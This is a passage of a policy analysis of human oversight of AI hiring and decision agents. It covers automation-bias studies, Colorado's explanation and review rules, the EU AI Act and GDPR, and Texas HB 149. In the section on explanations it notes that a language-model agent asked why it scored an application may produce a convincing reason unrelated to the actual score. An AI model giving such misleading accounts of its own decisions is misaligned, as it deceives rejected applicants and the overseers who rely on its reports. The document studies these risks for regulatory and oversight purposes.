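Unlike a wrong diagnosis, which a doctor could find in the case itself, discrimination may not be visible in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated language models that had different levels of racial bias. The white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men in the CVs were equally qualified (University of Washington, 2025). Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favored one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time (TechRepublic, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring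 Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*).

The candidates were equally qualified, so no single recommendation was wrong. Even a careful recruiter who reviewed the cases one by one would have found nothing to correct.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

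*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of those nine recruited online workers, who do many small tasks as fast as possible and had no stake in the result. All four studies that found no such evidence tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the problem, although the doctors in Pakistan were also experts doing something close to their normal work.

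*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale. The trial does not show what they would have done if the chatbot had given them a wrong assessment.

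Most of these experiments measured errors of commission, but hiring agents also cause errors of omission. If the agent that shortlists ten of 87 applicants wrongly leaves out the best one, the recruiter sees no bad advice to reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that its low rates do not cover such cases.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. The mammogram experiment suggests that junior staff are also the least likely to notice when an agent is wrong, so the fact that they gain most from its help is not a good reason for an employer to have them oversee it.

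### Time and information

Small differences in effort can affect whether people correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions they believed came from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Many workplace systems also make correction harder. For example, a recruiter can accept a score with one click but has to fill in a form to change it. An employer could make accepting and changing a score equally easy, or require a short reason for both.

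In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher.

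Under time pressure, the experts gave in to wrong advice about as often as before, but their estimates were further from the truth. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers had too little data for formal statistical tests. Wilson and colleagues also limited their participants' time, to imitate the roughly one minute screeners spend on a CV, so their findings apply mainly to hurried review.

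More information does not always help people catch AI errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against source documents. Some had only the full document, some also had passages retrieved from it by a search tool, and others had an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking faster, but the explanations led people to trust the answers more and miss more of the wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document may have been better for complex ones.

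By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that radiologists were more accurate when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses.

One likely reason for the difference is how easily people could check the explanation. A radiologist can compare each step with the image. *Trusting the Tool* reports earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A recruiter can check "no forklift licence" against the application in seconds, but cannot check "limited potential for growth" against anything. The vendor should therefore show the register's actual answer beside the score, not only a paragraph justifying the score.

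### Freedom to disagree

There is less evidence on whether overseers feel free to disagree. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from their experiment. The professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines, even when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession, but their answers are plausible, because a recruiter whose employer has just paid for an agent to speed up hiring has little reason to slow it down.

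Formal authority under Article 26(2) does not solve this by itself. The employer can help by telling overseers in advance when it expects them to depart from the score. The professionals asked for such guidance, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's account of the study, recommends it. For example, the employer could tell recruiters to set a score aside whenever a register search has failed or the agent has penalised a gap that the applicant explains.

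Freedom to disagree also lets overseers act on their own prejudices. In the experiment, professionals who said they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them, and this effect was about as strong with an AI as without one. Because recruiters can override even a fair system in biased ways, the employer needs to check both their overrides and the scores they accept for bias.

### Designs that may improve oversight

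Some researchers reply that these failures come from poorly designed oversight and that better designs would work. One proposal is to have the overseer make a judgment before seeing the AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors that cancelled each other out. Separate judgments help preserve this benefit, since a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its error.

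Asking people for their own judgment first only partly solves the problem. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all gave one, and they still abandoned 38 correct answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites research in which such methods reduced over-reliance without making people better at telling when to rely on the AI. An employer could avoid part of this problem by keeping both the recruiter's judgment and the agent's, and sending disagreements to a second recruiter, so that the first is never asked to reconsider. But someone then has to assess every application in full, which takes up most of the time the agent saves. The method makes more sense for a sample of applications, or for applicants close to the cut-off.

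Warnings about particular cases also seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors trained in AI, using a newer version of ChatGPT and again planting errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these aids (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

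The improvement is promising, though the trial cannot show which of the aids produced it. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error. If all three also mark down parents for career gaps, as the agent does, the light will be green for those applicants despite the error.

Another proposal is to plant errors in the overseers' normal work. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The trials with doctors used planted errors to measure performance, but did not test whether regular planting keeps people alert. For AI oversight, the evidence therefore better supports using planted errors to test overseers than to keep them alert. A test needs a fair number of cases. If a recruiter catches 18 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The employer should use invented applications so that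 no real applicant loses an interview because of a missed error.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. It reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The Act as adopted does not expressly require testing overseers in this way.

Limits on caseloads have the most intuitive appeal but the least direct evidence. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reproduces Green's comment that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. But none of these experiments tested a cap on cases, and the results on time pressure are mixed. A cap is also expensive, because reviewing 87 applications at six minutes each takes nearly nine hours.

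Carefully reviewing a random sample may be a better use of the recruiter's time. If a fault affects 5% of a large number of rejections, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. Even if the recruiter recognises only half the affected cases, the chance of finding the fault is 78%. Reviewing 60 rejections at six minutes each takes six hours, while glancing at 1,000 for one minute each takes almost 17. Sampling finds faults in the system but does not protect every applicant, so an employer that finds a fault has to go back through the other rejections.

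Employers could also have the agent and the recruiter judge different things. For example, the agent might check certificates while the recruiter assesses experience. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

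Green proposed that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one and show that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. The EU Act does not go this far. Article 26(2) concerns the qualities and support that overseers have, and a deployer can satisfy it without measuring how many errors they catch. An employer can still measure this voluntarily before launch by planting errors for its recruiters to find. If they miss most of them, the employer should remove the agent's permission to send rejections before it considers more training.

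## Explanation and human review after an adverse decision

If a company's overseers miss an error, the person it affects may be the only one who can point it out. The warehouse applicant knows that their safety certificate is valid, but cannot correct the mistake without learning that the agent failed to find the certificate. Colorado's act gives people an explanation and an opportunity for human review after an adverse outcome. In the EU, the AI Act provides a right to an explanation, and the GDPR provides a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

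### What a rejected applicant receives

Suppose the company in Denver rejects the applicant on 1 March. It must provide an explanation by 31 March. The explanation must include a simple way to request the agent's name, version number and developer, as well as the types, categories and sources of personal data the agent used. Under the text the Colorado General Assembly passed, the company owes these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information. It must describe the agent's role whether or not the developer has supplied that information.

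The company may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant that it has withheld something. It does not have to disclose information that would compromise the fraud-prevention or cybersecurity programmes it must run by law.

The statute does not expressly require the company to give reasons for the rejection, so the company could write "An automated system scored your application, and a recruiter considered the score", which might be true of every rejected applicant. Samayoa (2026) objected in *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it* that describing the AI's role in plain language does not explain its reasoning. That criticism applies to the statute's text, but the legislature also told the attorney general to write rules that would give people "meaningful and understandable information" about these decisions.

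### Specific reasons and named sources

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft covered explanations in Rule 6 and correction and review in Rule 7. These became Rules 7 and 8 in the October draft and the adopted text.

The August draft required the company to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. A reference to its internal policies was too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" was specific enough. If a reason rested on an inference, the company had to identify the inference and the data behind it, and if a reason rested on a score, it had to disclose the score. It also had to identify any fact that led to an automatic denial and any missing information it needed to make a decision.

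In the warehouse case, the company might have to tell the applicant in writing that the agent scored them 38 out of 100, mainly because it found no safety certificate in the Colorado register, and that the recruiter looked only at the ranked list. The applicant could then reply that another state had issued the certificate.

The August draft also required the company, on request, to name each source of personal data, including the original source behind a data broker. The company would have to name the specific register, not just "public records." According to Crenshaw, the October draft kept this requirement and presumed that a deployer knows which sources its vendor uses. Crenshaw called tracing these sources infeasible for companies with many vendors. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, asked that companies be allowed to disclose categories of sources when they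 could not trace each one.

Crenshaw also argued that the statute's reference to "types, categories, and sources" would make no sense if companies had to name every source. This argument is weak because the two kinds of information serve different purposes. An applicant can learn from "criminal history" what the agent considered, and from the name of the court where to get a mistake corrected. The practical objection is stronger because a data broker may refuse to reveal where it obtained a record, and the statute requires a deployer to disclose only what it can with the developer's information. A presumption that the deployer knows everything is hard to reconcile with that limit.

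The August draft may also have left a gap when employers used background reports. An employer that added details about the tool and the applicant's rights to the notice required by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act owed no separate Colorado disclosure. But the federal notice mainly identifies the agency that supplied the report and explains how to dispute it, and the employer does not have to give its reasons. If the agent rejected an applicant after reading a background report, that applicant could therefore have learned less than one it rejected on the application alone.

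### When the company cannot explain the AI's role

Under the August draft, a company that cannot explain the tool's role breaches the act. This matters most when a developer cannot or will not explain its product. The developer must give deployers the information they reasonably need for their disclosures, and must tell them if it withholds any. An employer told that information has been withheld should not use the agent until it has another way to explain the scores, because it cannot blame the developer for a missing description of the agent's role.

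A company's explanation can also be wrong. If the company asks an agent built on a language model why it gave an application a score of 38, the agent may produce a convincing reason that had little to do with the score. A better check is to rerun the application several times with the missing certificate added. If the score rises to about 74, the missing certificate mattered a great deal. If it rises only to 40, a letter naming the missing certificate as the principal reason would be inaccurate.

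The draft required only the principal reasons for a decision. Developers can fairly say that no short explanation captures everything a complex model does, but the draft did not require a complete account. Federal law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and they have done so while using statistical scoring models. The duty may rule out some hiring and lending products, which seems reasonable if nobody can tell rejected applicants why they were rejected.

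### Correcting the data

The applicant can ask the company for the personal data it used and ask it to correct anything factually incorrect or materially inaccurate. Under the August draft, the applicant's word was enough to establish that data was wrong if the company got the data from someone else and had no documents to support it.

The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant can correct the missing certificate but cannot demand a score of 80. The August draft partly solved this by letting the applicant ask for reconsideration based on the corrected data. The company then had to repeat the decision process, which would produce a new score, and send the applicant the result.

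Reconsideration helps less when the data is right but the judgment is poor. Suppose the agent reads every job on the application correctly but gives no credit for leading a team in the army. The applicant has no data to correct and needs a person to reassess that experience.

Crenshaw objected to disclosing scores, warning that competitors or fraudsters could use them to work out how a model operates. He wanted companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. The risk exists if someone can submit thousands of invented applications and compare the results, but one applicant's score reveals very little. The statute also already protects trade secrets. Without the score, the applicant may not know there is anything to contest.

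The October draft also required the company to list, within 15 days, every third party that held relevant data and to explain how to exercise rights with each one. Crenshaw asked for 45 days and for a duty to name only the firm that had supplied the data directly. The longer period would be a modest concession in many cases but a larger one in hiring, where the job may be filled before the list arrives.

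### What makes a human review meaningful

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review has five elements, one of which is that the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. A human resources assistant who can only recommend reopening a case does not have that authority. The August draft added that senior managers must not steer the reviewer's decision and that the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation.

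The reviewer must also consider relevant, available primary evidence. For the warehouse job, that means the application, the certificate and anything the applicant sends with the request. The agent's summary of the application is not primary evidence.

The statute requires training but doesn't specify its content. In the August draft, the training covered accuracy and objectivity, the information the tool considers, and enough subject knowledge to recognise when more evidence would help. For example, a reviewer of warehouse applications would need to know which certificates are equivalent.

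The fourth element, which is the hardest to prove, requires that the reviewer not default to the AI output. The reviewer may agree with that output, but only after assessing the case.

The reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use and material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind the output. The developer does not have to reveal its source code or model weights. If the agent searches only one state's register, the reviewer has to know that, or the missing certificate will look like the applicant's fault.

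Crenshaw argued in October that the draft rule on human review, Rule 8.7, went too far because the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That account omits three of the statute's five elements. The argument is stronger against the requirement that the reviewer be independent, which the statute does not mention. But the August draft required independence only "whenever feasible", so a firm with one manager could still let that manager review the case. Independence also supports the rule against defaulting to the system's output, because a recruiter who has already accepted a score has a reason to defend it.

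Staney reports that, under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. The August draft contained the same ban on ADMT. The ban may be narrower than it looks, because tools that only summarise are not ADMT. A reviewer who relied on an incomplete AI summary could repeat the agent's mistake even without seeing its score.

### Checking the software or checking the evidence

The August draft allowed different kinds of review for different problems. If the tool seemed to have malfunctioned, the company could correct it and rerun the decision. If the tool had lacked important information or considered the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably have to look at the evidence.

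In one of the department's examples, a property company decides not to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts that the tenant will not pay. The software counted violations of the rental agreement but had no record that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Running it again without that information would not help, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence.

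Another example is harder to reconcile with the statute. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum. Under the August draft, the review could end there, without the reviewer substantively examining the underlying evidence.

This shortcut makes sense if the credit score settles the matter, since further reading would not raise it above the limit. But the statute requires every reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. If the customer has sent a letter from the credit agency admitting an error, the software may have worked correctly and still produced the wrong result. The shortcut should apply only when the customer has raised nothing that could change the outcome.

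### Commercially reasonable review

The act does not define the phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable", which limits the right to review. The words "to the extent" suggest that a company facing high costs should try to offer a more limited review before refusing one altogether.

The August draft listed factors for deciding whether a review was reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it was reversible, the value of looking at the evidence, the company's size and the cost. The company had to prove with specific evidence that a review would not be reasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. The company could rebut this by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

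SIFMA wanted "basic human need" to mean food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to exclude lending decisions. Excluding all lending would be too broad, because a family may lose its home if a lender refuses to change the terms of a mortgage. Refusing someone a store card, however, clearly belongs outside the presumption.

A warehouse job may not count as a basic human need, so the other factors would matter more. If the company rejects 80 people, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take two hours in total, which would be hard to call unreasonable. A retailer that rejects 100,000 applicants would need 2,500 hours at the same rate, more than a year's work for one full-time employee. But reading all those applications for six minutes each would have taken 10,000 hours, so the reviews would use only a quarter of the time the agent saved.

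AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, also argued that a couple of months was too short to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to evidence and build systems to track their work. This is a good argument for more time, but not for a weaker review, because a lender that already knows how to assess a loan application has much of the expertise it needs.

SIFMA also wanted the definition of financial services to exclude loan servicing and debt collection, but PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly include both. In an example from the August draft, a bank used AI to decide which overdue credit card account to send to debt collectors, and had to explain the decision to the customer.

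In October, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay objected that deployers could use some provisions of the draft rules to evade responsibility. The commercial limit on review partly supports this concern, because a company can refuse a review and the applicant cannot sue under the act. But the limit comes from the statute, so the attorney general cannot remove it by rule. Requiring the company to prove its case for refusing, as the August draft did, is probably the strongest protection the rules can offer.

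### A reviewer who takes seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PXDX compared the patient's diagnosis with the treatment and flagged combinations that were not on Cigna's list. Former Cigna doctors said the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

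At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each file, they would have needed 10,000.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster. It also pointed out that the process did not deny anyone care because patients had already been treated, although they could still be left with the bill.

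Although the case predates Colorado's act and the doctors were making initial decisions rather than reviewing them after a complaint, it is a good test of the definition. The doctors had authority to approve a claim and years of medical training, so a company could meet the requirements for authority and training. But nobody can consider the evidence in a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and signing a batch of denials that software has prepared is defaulting to its output.

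Cigna's best defence would be that a mismatched code was the whole reason for the denial, so nothing else in the patient's file was relevant. The same argument could apply to rejecting a job applicant who lacks a legally required licence. It is reasonable for a first decision if the rule has no exceptions, but much weaker once the patient has asked for a review and explained why the treatment was necessary, because the reviewer has new evidence to consider.

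Colorado's act would not forbid a recruiter from signing 300 initial rejections in six minutes. That speed would, however, be good evidence that the agent had materially influenced the rejections, which would trigger the duties to explain and review. The company would breach the act if it handled the requests for review in the same way.

### Proof that the reviewer did not default

A very short review time can prove that the reviewer did not read the file, but a long one may only mean that they left the application open during lunch. The outcome of the review is not much help either. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, but a reviewer can reverse every rejection, or confirm every one, without reading anything.

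Written reasons are more useful if they refer to the particular case. The August draft required reasons "specific to the evidence provided" and did not accept a restatement of the tool's general logic, so "Score confirmed after review" would fail. If a reviewer writes that the applicant's certificate expired in June and that the applicant has booked but not completed a renewal course, the reviewer has evidently looked at the documents.

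The draft required a record of the evidence available to the reviewer, which would not show whether the reviewer had looked at it. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed with the department in October, called for records of what reviewers actually considered. A company could do this by logging which documents the reviewer opened and having the reviewer cite them in the reasons.

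Reviewers, like overseers, benefit from writing a provisional conclusion before seeing the agent's score. They can then study the score and the factors behind it, and explain any change of mind.

A company can test its review process with invented applications, giving some reviewers a file with a score of 38 and others the same file with a score of 78. If the reviewers usually agree with whichever score they see, they are defaulting to it.

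In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had made the decisions, but it had not shown what those employees contributed or what qualifications or knowledge they had. The court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

### Explanation and intervention in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a critical infrastructure system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

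The rejected applicant in Lyon could get an explanation under Article 86 even if a recruiter made the final decision, but would have to ask for it. The company in Denver must send one without being asked. Article 86 does not give the applicant a right to a new decision.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may make a significant decision by automated means alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

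| | Colorado | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Adverse outcomes that AI materially influenced | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing |
| Explanation | Automatic, within 30 days | On request, with no fixed deadline | On request under Article 15, normally within one month |
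| Human review | On request, if commercially reasonable | None | On request, if the company relies on a contract or consent |

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies when a recruiter approves every rejection without thinking. European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result, which is close to Colorado's definition. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, Article 22 can also cover a score if the recruiter draws strongly on it.

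People therefore have fewer rights when the first decision involved real human judgment. If the recruiter in Lyon assessed the application properly, the applicant can ask for an explanation under the AI Act but has no right to another human assessment under Article 22 of the GDPR. In Denver, the same independent judgment could put the decision outside Colorado's act. This is sensible when the recruiter was careful, but it gives companies a reason to exaggerate what their recruiters do.

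The GDPR's right to information can require a detailed explanation of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the process had used her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. If the credit agency claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's. In Colorado, the company makes the first judgment about what is a trade secret.

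The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend Article 22, but the European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 in a separate package on data law. The change would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Banks could then automate loan refusals more easily, but customers would keep their right to human intervention.

### Override before a decision and review after it

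The EU's design rules let an overseer stop a wrong rejection before it goes out. Colorado's review starts only after the rejection and only if the applicant asks for it, which many won't. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. If an agent wrongly rejects 50 people and 5% of them request a review, even a perfect reviewer would help only two or three. An overseer who checked every rejection beforehand and caught half the errors would help 25.

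A later review can still find errors that an earlier one would miss. The applicant knows about the certificate from another state, which the overseer is unaware of. The reviewer may also have half an hour for a case that the recruiter had to decide in one minute.

Delay is the main weakness of the review process in hiring. The adopted Colorado rules give the company 45 days to complete a review. An applicant who learns of the agent's role on day 30 and immediately asks for a review might wait until day 75 for an answer. If the applicant first requests their personal data, which could take another 45 days under the August draft, the answer might not come until day 120. By then the company will usually have hired someone else.

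The August draft required companies to suspend an adverse outcome during a review "where possible". A landlord can often let a tenant stay for another month, and a benefits agency can continue payments. An employer is less likely to hold a job open, so it should send its explanation with the rejection and review urgent cases within days. If the job is no longer available, the employer can at least consider the applicant for the next vacancy.

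A successful review may also reveal a fault that affected other people. If the agent failed to find certificates from other states, the company can search its records for everyone it rejected for that reason. Colorado's act does not expressly require this search, so the company could reverse one rejection and leave identical mistakes in place for applicants who never asked for a review.

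## What the Texas law requires instead

Texas House Bill 149, passed in 2025, covers any AI system and mainly prohibits certain purposes. It has no high-risk category and no express logging, override or assessment duties for private companies. If the company in Houston rejects the applicant who scored 38, the act gives that applicant no right to an explanation, a correction or a human review.

### Prohibited purposes

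Several other prohibitions apply to everyone, as the ban on intentional discrimination does. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime. The act also prohibits systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, and systems whose "sole intent" is to impair someone's rights under the US Constitution. The last ban will rarely apply, because a company will usually have another intent too, such as saving money.

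Two prohibitions apply only to government bodies. They may not use AI to give people social scores that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. They also may not use it to identify individuals from biometric data or images gathered online without consent, if the gathering infringes those individuals' rights.

The ban on discrimination adds little in insurance and banking. It does not apply to insurance services if the insurer is subject to the state's insurance rules on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the ban if it follows all federal and state banking laws.

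One rule does require private companies to act in advance. An older Texas law generally requires informed consent before a company captures biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, and breaching that law now also breaches HB 149. An employer whose agent analysed applicants' voiceprints might need their consent, but the warehouse agent reads only text.

HB 149 requires government agencies and health-care providers to tell people when they are interacting with AI. Agencies must do so even when this is obvious. Health-care providers must do so by the date they first provide the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The law therefore requires a benefits agency to give notice of a chatbot, but not of software that scores claims in the background.

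### What the earlier drafts would have required

Texas came close to passing a law much more like the EU's. Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione circulated a first draft before the 2025 legislative session. GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* reports that the draft incorporated recommendations to limit regulation to high-risk systems.

That draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, required deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", which is almost the wording of Article 26 of the EU Act. This duty had gone by the time Capriglione filed the bill in December 2024. As filed, Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* still required deployers of high-risk systems to:

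- Assess the risks of discrimination and adopt a risk-management policy before deployment.
- Complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and keep the assessments for at least three years after the final deployment.
- Suspend a system that they had reason to believe did not comply.
- Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to consumers, who could also appeal some harmful decisions.

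Neither version required automatic event logs. Under HB 1709, an AI output made a system high-risk only if the deployer weighed it more heavily than any other factor. An AI score worth 20% of a hiring decision, alongside an interview worth 80%, would not have made the system high-risk.

HB 1709 might have done little for job applicants anyway. It listed employment among its consequential decisions, but its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context, so an employer could have argued that applicants had no right to an explanation. The first draft had avoided this problem by counting every Texas resident as a consumer.

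HB 149 dropped HB 1709's high-risk category and, with it, the assessments, the risk policy, the duty to suspend and the rights to appeal and explanation. It kept several of the prohibitions in narrower form. Neither bill includes a reason for dropping the duties, but the cost of compliance is the most likely one. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, reported critics' warnings that HB 1709's heavy obligations could stall AI progress in the United States. The House passed HB 149 in April 2025 by 146 votes to 3.

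Federal politics may have made legislators more cautious. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Abbott told state agencies to protect their federal funding if the ban passed. But he gave this instruction after the legislature had narrowed the bill, so it cannot show why legislators narrowed it.

### What the attorney general may demand

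Section 552.103 lists eight kinds of information that the attorney general may request in a civil investigative demand, which can follow an online complaint. Most come almost word for word from the impact assessment in HB 1709.

| Information the attorney general may request | Example from the warehouse company | In HB 1709's impact assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits | Ranking applicants for supervisor jobs | Yes |
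| Type of data used to program or train the system | Past applications and hiring results | No, but in the developer's report |
| Categories of input data | Work history and certificates | Yes |
| Outputs | A score from 0 to 100 | Yes |
| Metrics for evaluating performance | Share of high scorers who stay a year | Yes |
| Known limitations | The agent searches only one register | Yes |
| Monitoring after deployment and user safeguards, including a deployer's oversight process | A monthly check of rejected applications | Yes |
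| Other relevant documents reasonably necessary to the investigation | Logs, emails and test results | No |

The legislature turned a yearly assessment into questions that a company has to answer only if someone complains. It also left out the part of the assessment that mattered most for discrimination, an analysis of the known or foreseeable risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

Five of the eight items require only a "high-level description" or a description of the type of data. The seventh item comes closest to the EU's rules on human oversight, because it covers how a deployer oversees the system and learns from problems. But the act does not require a deployer to have such a process. The Houston company would not breach the act merely by answering truthfully that nobody monitors the agent.

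The eighth item is the broadest. It could cover the agent's logs and the recruiter's messages if the company has kept them, but it does not require the company to create them.

Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* notes that a single complaint is enough for a demand. In this respect HB 149 is stricter on companies than HB 1709, which required the attorney general to have reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. But the act creates the form for consumers, and a job applicant probably does not count as one. The attorney general could reply, also with support in the text, that section 552.103 requires only "a complaint" through the form, whoever sent it.

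The attorney general can also investigate under the state's older deceptive trade practices law. According to Kelley Drye's *AG Watch*, the Texas Supreme Court has confirmed that demands under that law can rest on reasonable belief, without proof. This route suits false claims about a product better than unfair hiring. In Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin describes a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technology, which had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000 for its hospital software. A vendor that advertised, without evidence, that its hiring agent was free of bias would run a similar risk. Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026) reports that Texas also relied on the deceptive trade practices law when it sued OpenAI in October 2026.

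### Defences for companies that discover a violation

Section 552.105(e) protects a defendant from liability in two situations. The first is when another person uses the defendant's system in a prohibited way. A vendor that sells an ordinary hiring agent is therefore not liable if an employer sets it up to exclude women.

The second is when the defendant discovers a violation through any of the following:

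- Feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred.
- Testing, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.
- Following guidelines from state agencies.
- An internal review process, if the defendant also substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

The act names one such framework, the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose AI guidance is voluntary. Law firms describe this part of the defence differently. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* presents substantial compliance with NIST's profile as a defence in itself. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* describes a safe harbour for companies that find violations "through their own efforts". The second reading fits the statute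 better, because the sentence about NIST ends with "an internal review process", which makes sense only as a way to discover violations. A company that never found the violation therefore cannot safely rely on the defence, however good its risk policy is.

Keeping records makes these defences easier to prove, but the defences don't require it. Suppose a manager in Houston secretly instructs the agent to give women lower scores for night-shift jobs, and a quarterly test reveals the difference. The company may need a dated test report and a history of the agent's instructions to prove how it discovered the violation, and that it did so before the attorney general wrote. Records also help a company use the act's 60-day period for curing violations, because the company must supply documents showing how it cured the problem.

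The wording does not expressly require a defendant to correct what it discovers, so a company could argue that finding the manager's instruction was enough. It also covers "feedback" from any person who believes a violation has occurred, which could include the complaint that started the investigation. Almost every defendant would escape liability on that reading, so a court would probably look for a narrower one.

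### When records become evidence of intent

The same records can help the state prove intent, which is hard to do from an agent's outputs. An instruction to lower women's scores is direct evidence of intent, and emails, prompts and notes on why someone rejected a proposed fix could also reveal it.

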